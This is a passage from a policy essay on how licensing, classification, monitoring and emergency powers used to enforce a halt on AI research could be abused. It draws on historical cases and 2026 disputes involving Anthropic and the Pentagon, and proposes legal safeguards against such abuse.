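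Oppenheimer had a hearing, but not a fair one. The FBI tapped his phone and passed reports of his conversations with his lawyers to Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, who wanted Oppenheimer out. His lead lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room during secret testimony. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer died, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

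The chemist Linus Pauling did not get a hearing. In early 1952 he asked for a passport to attend a London meeting on the structure of proteins, a field he led. The State Department refused, saying the trip would not serve the best interests of the United States. Officials suspected him of communism, which he denied under oath. After protests he got a limited passport that summer, and he was able to travel to Stockholm in 1954 to collect a Nobel Prize. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), a case brought by the artist Rockwell Kent, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress had never authorised the department to refuse passports over people's beliefs.

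If researchers needed a licence, an official could refuse one without alleging any offence, as the passport office did, or revoke one after a dispute over policy, as the commission did.

### Soviet genetics and Chinese papers on COVID-19

The Soviet government suppressed genetics. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genes, promised quick gains in harvests, and officials condemned classical genetics as bourgeois and useless to farmers. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko told a conference that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Universities then dismissed geneticists and rewrote their courses. The field did not recover until Nikita Khrushchev fell from power in 1964.

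Soviet physicists fared better. Ideologues planned a similar conference against relativity and quantum mechanics in 1949, but the government cancelled it. According to a story the historian David Holloway tells, the bomb project's scientific leader had warned that no one could build a bomb without those theories. A government enforcing an AI ban could likewise suppress research it disliked while sparing whatever its own military needed.

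China used prepublication review for political ends in 2020. In March, officials ordered that papers on the origin of COVID-19 go first to a university committee, then to the education ministry, then to a task force under the cabinet. Researchers could send a paper to a journal only after the task force approved it. Two universities posted the rule online and later took the notices down. CNN reported the rule in April. In December, the Associated Press published internal documents that presented the scheme as a way to coordinate research and gave propaganda officials a role in guiding publication.

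The effects of review are hard to measure, which is part of the problem with it. Chinese health officials started swabbing the Wuhan market linked to early COVID-19 cases on 1 January 2020 but did not post their analysis until February 2022. Review may have caused the delay, or the work may have been slow. Outsiders can't tell which, because they have no rejected drafts to compare.

### American visas and grants since 2025

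In May 2025 the US State Department announced visa restrictions on foreigners who help foreign governments censor Americans, with the stated aim of protecting Americans' free speech. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which sued in March 2026, argues that officials widened the policy into a campaign against foreigners who study misinformation, check facts or moderate online content. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026), the department has used the policy to bar people, including leaders of the coalition's member organisations, from the country or to seek their removal.

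The policy gives officials much discretion. It authorises investigations of people suspected of helping with censorship but does not require officials to deny visas or deport anyone, according to Ars Technica's *Judge* (2026). Researchers cannot tell what work will lead to an investigation. Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026) reports that the government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the coalition had suffered no injury. On 14 July Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the suit proceeds. He found that the coalition would probably prove viewpoint discrimination, according to the Human Rights Research Center.

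Grants gave officials a second means of control. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health cancelled hundreds of grants, many of them on racial differences in health or on transgender patients, saying the projects no longer matched its priorities. Agencies may change their priorities, but in June Judge William Young, in Boston, ruled these cancellations unlawful and said he had never seen such clear racial discrimination by the government. In August the Supreme Court voted five to four to let the agency withhold the money while the case continued, because claims for grant money probably belonged in a different court. It left in place Young's ruling against the internal guidance behind the cancellations.

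The administration also froze about $2.2 billion in grants to Harvard in April 2025, hours after the university rejected demands that included an audit of viewpoint diversity among its staff and students. Officials said they were fighting antisemitism on campus. In September Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that this was a pretext and that the government had punished Harvard for protected speech. The government appealed in December.

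A government enforcing a research ban would have the same leverage, because many AI researchers are foreign and many academics depend on federal grants. It would also have a reason to investigate any project it chose.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration has renamed the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions on military use of its model Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days in late February 2026 to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would either label it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security,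 or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even business unrelated to defence.

The government has given several reasons for its measures against Anthropic. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in a memo that the military would depend on a black box controlled by a hostile party, which might disable or alter it during a war. He also wrote that Anthropic had wanted a say in operations, had questioned one use of Claude during active fighting, and had become increasingly hostile in the press. In court, government lawyers argued that AI models are too large and opaque to evaluate like ordinary hardware, according to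 Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a group aligned with Trump. He argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty the armed forces should not have to accept.

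Judge Rita Lin found that the evidence did not support the fear of sabotage. Anthropic had shown, and the government had not rebutted, that it could not access or change a model once the military had installed it. The government dropped most of its argument about secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque models, which left "trust" as its remaining justification. Michael wrote his four-page memo after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Two days later, on 4 March, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. On 27 August Lin ruled that the measures were illegal retaliation for criticising the government and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before they were imposed.

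The Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld that order by two votes to one. The court found that a failed contract negotiation, not the company's public statements, had prompted the exclusion. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account, notes that the court also cited Anthropic's doubts about the government's "AI-first" strategy, apparently treating disagreement itself as a risk. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

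The contract dispute is a plausible reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. But the dispute does not explain why a caterer with an army contract should have to stop using Claude for its own accounts. Retaliation is a much better explanation for that requirement.

### The June order on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 because of a government order, the export-control directive of 12 June 2026, which barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the government's letter "did not provide specific details" of the security concern. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying.

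Officials may well have had a good reason for this order, and we shouldn't assume it was part of the Pentagon's quarrel. But a company can't show that an order is mistaken if officials don't explain it. A researcher would have the same problem if an agency classified their optimiser without giving reasons.

### Which instrument is most open to which abuse?

Communications monitoring is the power most open to unauthorised uses, because messages collected for one purpose remain available for others. In 2001 Congress let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 the National Security Agency used that provision to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, on the theory that all of them were relevant. More than a dozen judges of the secret surveillance court approved the programme before an appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never allowed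 it.

| Route to abuse | Most exposed instrument | Why | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague definitions | Classification | Under a born-secret rule, the definition alone can make an idea illegal to share | Supply-chain orders, 2026 |
| Official discretion | Researcher licence | Officials can refuse without alleging an offence | Pauling, 1952 |
| Secret reasons | Classification | Explaining the decision might reveal the secret | Export order on Fable 5, 2026 |
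| Selective enforcement | Communications monitoring | Officials choose whom to watch, and most targets never find out | China Initiative, 2018 to 2022 |
| Retaliation | Researcher licence | Revoking one ends a person's work at once | Oppenheimer, 1954 |
| Unauthorised purposes | Communications monitoring | Stored messages can serve any later purpose | Phone records, 2006 to 2015 |

Some of these cases involved other powers, so the table matches them by how the abuse worked. Prepublication review ranks second on discretion and secret reasons, and is the best instrument for hiding an embarrassing result, as China's order suggests. Its abuse does less personal damage because a blocked author keeps her job and her other work, whereas Oppenheimer lost his role as a government adviser and Vavilov lost his freedom and then his life.

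### Would a long halt need a global police power?

Critics of a long halt argue that it would gradually turn into a police state. As algorithms improve, smaller and smaller machines can do forbidden training, so inspectors have to watch more and more people. Because one country outside the agreement could undo the halt, the inspections would have to cover every country. Whoever ran them would have more power over ordinary life than any government has today.

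A rough calculation shows when this argument starts to apply. Training with 10²⁴ FLOP in one week takes about 1,670 H100 chips. If algorithms currently cut the computation threefold a year, and a ban slows research to a fraction *s* of its present speed, the number of chips needed after *t* years is

*C* = 1,670 / 3^(*s* × *t*).

| Speed of research under the ban | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
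|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Part of a home computer | A phone | A phone |
| Half | 7 H100s | Part of a home computer | A phone |
| A quarter | 107 H100s | 7 H100s | One to five home computers |

The figures ignore memory limits and assume a trend that probably won't last thirty years. The critics still look right about a twenty-year halt with research continuing at half speed, because inspectors would then have to watch ordinary computers. If the ban slowed research to a quarter of its speed, inspectors would still be looking for machines costing roughly $200,000, which customs officers and auditors could find. So the critics' prediction depends on how well the research ban works, and an effective ban would itself require watching researchers closely.

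International enforcement can sometimes work without a world police force, as when International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check nuclear material in most countries with the governments' consent. But North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Consent fails with the states that matter most, and Scher and colleagues would let the coalition suppress AI projects in those states by force if necessary.

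The paper's introduction lists "some pathways for authoritarian risk" among the costs of the agreement, but says this risk is smaller than on the current trajectory. It argues that AI already threatens to concentrate power through mass surveillance, propaganda and police oppression, and that a superintelligence nobody controlled could permanently disempower everyone. It adds that even a 10% chance of extinction is far more than governments accept from nuclear plants.

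Even with no halt on AI research in force, China restricted the travel of its AI researchers, and the United States ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its models. Competition had already led both governments to treat researchers as strategic assets. Like a halt, a race could well produce secrecy rules and informants.

The comparison weighs the whole agreement against an uncontrolled race, but it should also consider limiting chips without monitoring researchers. That version would lose little in a halt of two or three years, since at threefold progress the draft's thresholds hold for about four years without a research ban. Monitoring is useful mainly in long halts, where the risk of abuse is also greatest. A halt would still leave governments with today's AI, since the draft permits them to keep using their existing models. Anthropic told the Pentagon that existing AI already makes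 possible surveillance that current law was not written to address, so a regime would not need superintelligence to watch its citizens.

The concession also barely addresses who would hold the power. The United States and China would each have a veto on the Executive Council. Chinese scientists have no independent court to protect them at home, and the cases above show that American courts can take months to stop an abuse. Scher and colleagues could fairly reply that an agreement without China would not stop AI, but including China makes strict limits on what the council may learn about individuals more important.

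### What duration does to emergency powers

Emergency powers tend to last. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force 46 years later because every president had renewed it each year. The law requires Congress to consider every six months whether an emergency should continue, but for more than four decades neither chamber voted on ending one. Egypt's state of emergency, declared after the assassination of President Anwar Sadat in 1981, lasted until 2012, and the government used it to hold opponents without trial.

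Even democracies with active courts can use emergency powers against political activists. France declared a state of emergency after attacks in Paris killed 130 people in November 2015. Within weeks, police used it to put at least two dozen climate activists under house arrest before a United Nations summit. The highest administrative court upheld the orders it reviewed that December, reasoning that the police were too stretched to handle protests as well. Parliament extended the emergency six times, then ended it in November 2017 after writing several of its powers into ordinary law.

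A halt on AI would be harder to end than measures taken against terrorism or in war. A terrorist campaign or a war usually stops visibly, but the halt would end when superintelligence could be made safe, and experts might dispute that indefinitely. After ten years without a disaster, supporters would credit the ban, opponents would say the danger had never been real, and nobody could run the experiment to settle it. The enforcement agencies would also employ many of the people best qualified to judge whether the halt could safely end. If lifting it required the council's approval, either the United States or China could prolong it by refusing.

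### Narrow definitions and independent courts

The two Anthropic rulings applied different statutes to the same facts. The 2010 law that Lin applied covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, while the 2018 law that the appeals court applied covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court distinguished Lin's ruling on this wording and did not reject it. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, would have required malicious intent under both laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

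One word may therefore have decided who was protected. The same analysis reports that the court resolved ambiguity in the government's favour because national security was at stake. A judge who took that approach to Article VIII would let officials decide what counts as a "dramatic" saving. Congress should instead state the required saving as a number in the statute and bar officials from using the power because of anyone's opinions about AI policy. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling may turn a tool associated with hostile suppliers into one for use against domestic companies.

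Courts have stopped several abuses, but some examine government requests more closely than others. From 1979 to 2012, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the secret body that approves wiretaps of suspected foreign agents, refused 11 of about 34,000 government applications (0.03%). Later figures are more informative because they also count changes. In 2017 the court received 1,614 applications. It refused 26 completely (1.6%), refused 50 in part and modified 391, which together make up 29% of applications.

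That is better than a rubber stamp, but the court usually hears only from the government, so it depends on the government's honesty. Its judges approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in them. Anthropic's lawyers could check the Pentagon's claims against its own emails, but Page couldn't challenge the applications because he didn't know about them. A court that approves the monitoring of AI researchers should therefore also hear from a lawyer with security clearance who argues the target's side.

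Ordinary courts are slow and sometimes deferential. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's order during the case, contrasting "financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military technology in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The full court has been less deferential. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings favouring the executive, and expects it to rehear this one. A doctoral student whose licence has lapsed probably can't wait as long for a rehearing as Anthropic can.

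### Who has to prove what, and by when

In most clearance disputes the burden of proof falls on the individual. Under the rule that applied to Oppenheimer, officials could grant a clearance only if it was "clearly consistent" with national security, so any doubt counted against him even after the board had found him loyal. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court confirmed that standard and largely barred outside reviewers from judging the merits of such decisions. A research licence modelled on clearances would likewise put the burden on the researcher and limit outside review. The *Freedman* conditions, which place the burden on the censor in film licensing, are a better model.

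There is good evidence that a second review changes classification decisions. Since 1996 a panel of senior officials from the State, Defense and Justice Departments and other agencies has heard appeals from people who want documents declassified. In its first fifteen years or so, it released at least part of what agencies had withheld in about two-thirds of the documents it decided. Requesters presumably appeal their best cases, so this rate overstates how often agencies are wrong overall. The rate is still striking because the panel's members belong to the same security establishment as the officials they overrule. Appeals have often taken years. The panel also cannot rule on nuclear Restricted Data, so a born-secret rule for AI modelled on the Atomic Energy Act would need its own appeals panel.

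Deadlines help only if agencies face consequences for missing them. American agencies have 20 working days to answer a freedom-of-information request and routinely miss that deadline, because the requester's main remedy is a lawsuit. The Pentagon skipped steps that Congress required before it could exclude Anthropic. Judge Lin counted comparable errors against the Pentagon, but the D.C. Circuit called the omission harmless. A law on AI research should void any order issued without the required steps, which would leave judges less room to excuse an omission.

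### Expiry dates, published counts and shared control

Expiry dates have a mixed record, but they have worked better where renewal needs a vote of Congress than where the president can renew the power. The business-records power behind the phone programme lapsed in March 2020 because the House and Senate could not agree on a renewal, and the wider surveillance law, Section 702, lapsed in June 2026 for a similar reason. The Iran emergency, by contrast, continues when Congress disagrees, because Congress has to act to end it. A sunset clause for research controls should require a new vote of the legislature to renew them, ideally by more than a bare majority after the first few years.

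Publishing counts of how often a power is used can change how officials use it. The FBI's searches for Americans in the Section 702 database fell from about 3 million in 2021 to 119,383 in 2022, around the time intelligence officials first published a figure. The bureau had already begun to change its search system under pressure from the surveillance court, so publication accounts for only part of the drop. Counts also leave out searches that nobody logs. Published figures on AI restrictions should include refusals, the average wait, the reasons given and the nationality of the people affected. Nationality figures would have exposed the pattern in the China Initiative sooner.

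Sharing control between states protects people less than it seems to. Interpol, the international police organisation, lets its members circulate wanted notices, and its constitution forbids political cases. China still kept a notice against Dolkun Isa, an exiled Uyghur activist living in Germany, for years until Interpol deleted it in 2018. Officials in other countries stopped or detained him when he travelled. A register of AI researchers open to every member of the treaty could be misused in the same way against an engineer who had fled China or come into conflict with the US government.

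The two vetoes on the draft's council would stop either government from widening the ban alone, but not from abusing its own part of the system, and each might overlook the other's abuses in exchange for silence about its own. To avoid taking part in such abuse, the treaty's office could keep records of chips, sites and projects, and leave the names of individuals with national agencies that answer to a court. A judge in the researcher's own country could require evidence of a specific forbidden project before the researcher's name was sent abroad. That step would protect almost nobody in China, where courts answer to the Communist Party, so the office would also need the power to refuse requests that look political.
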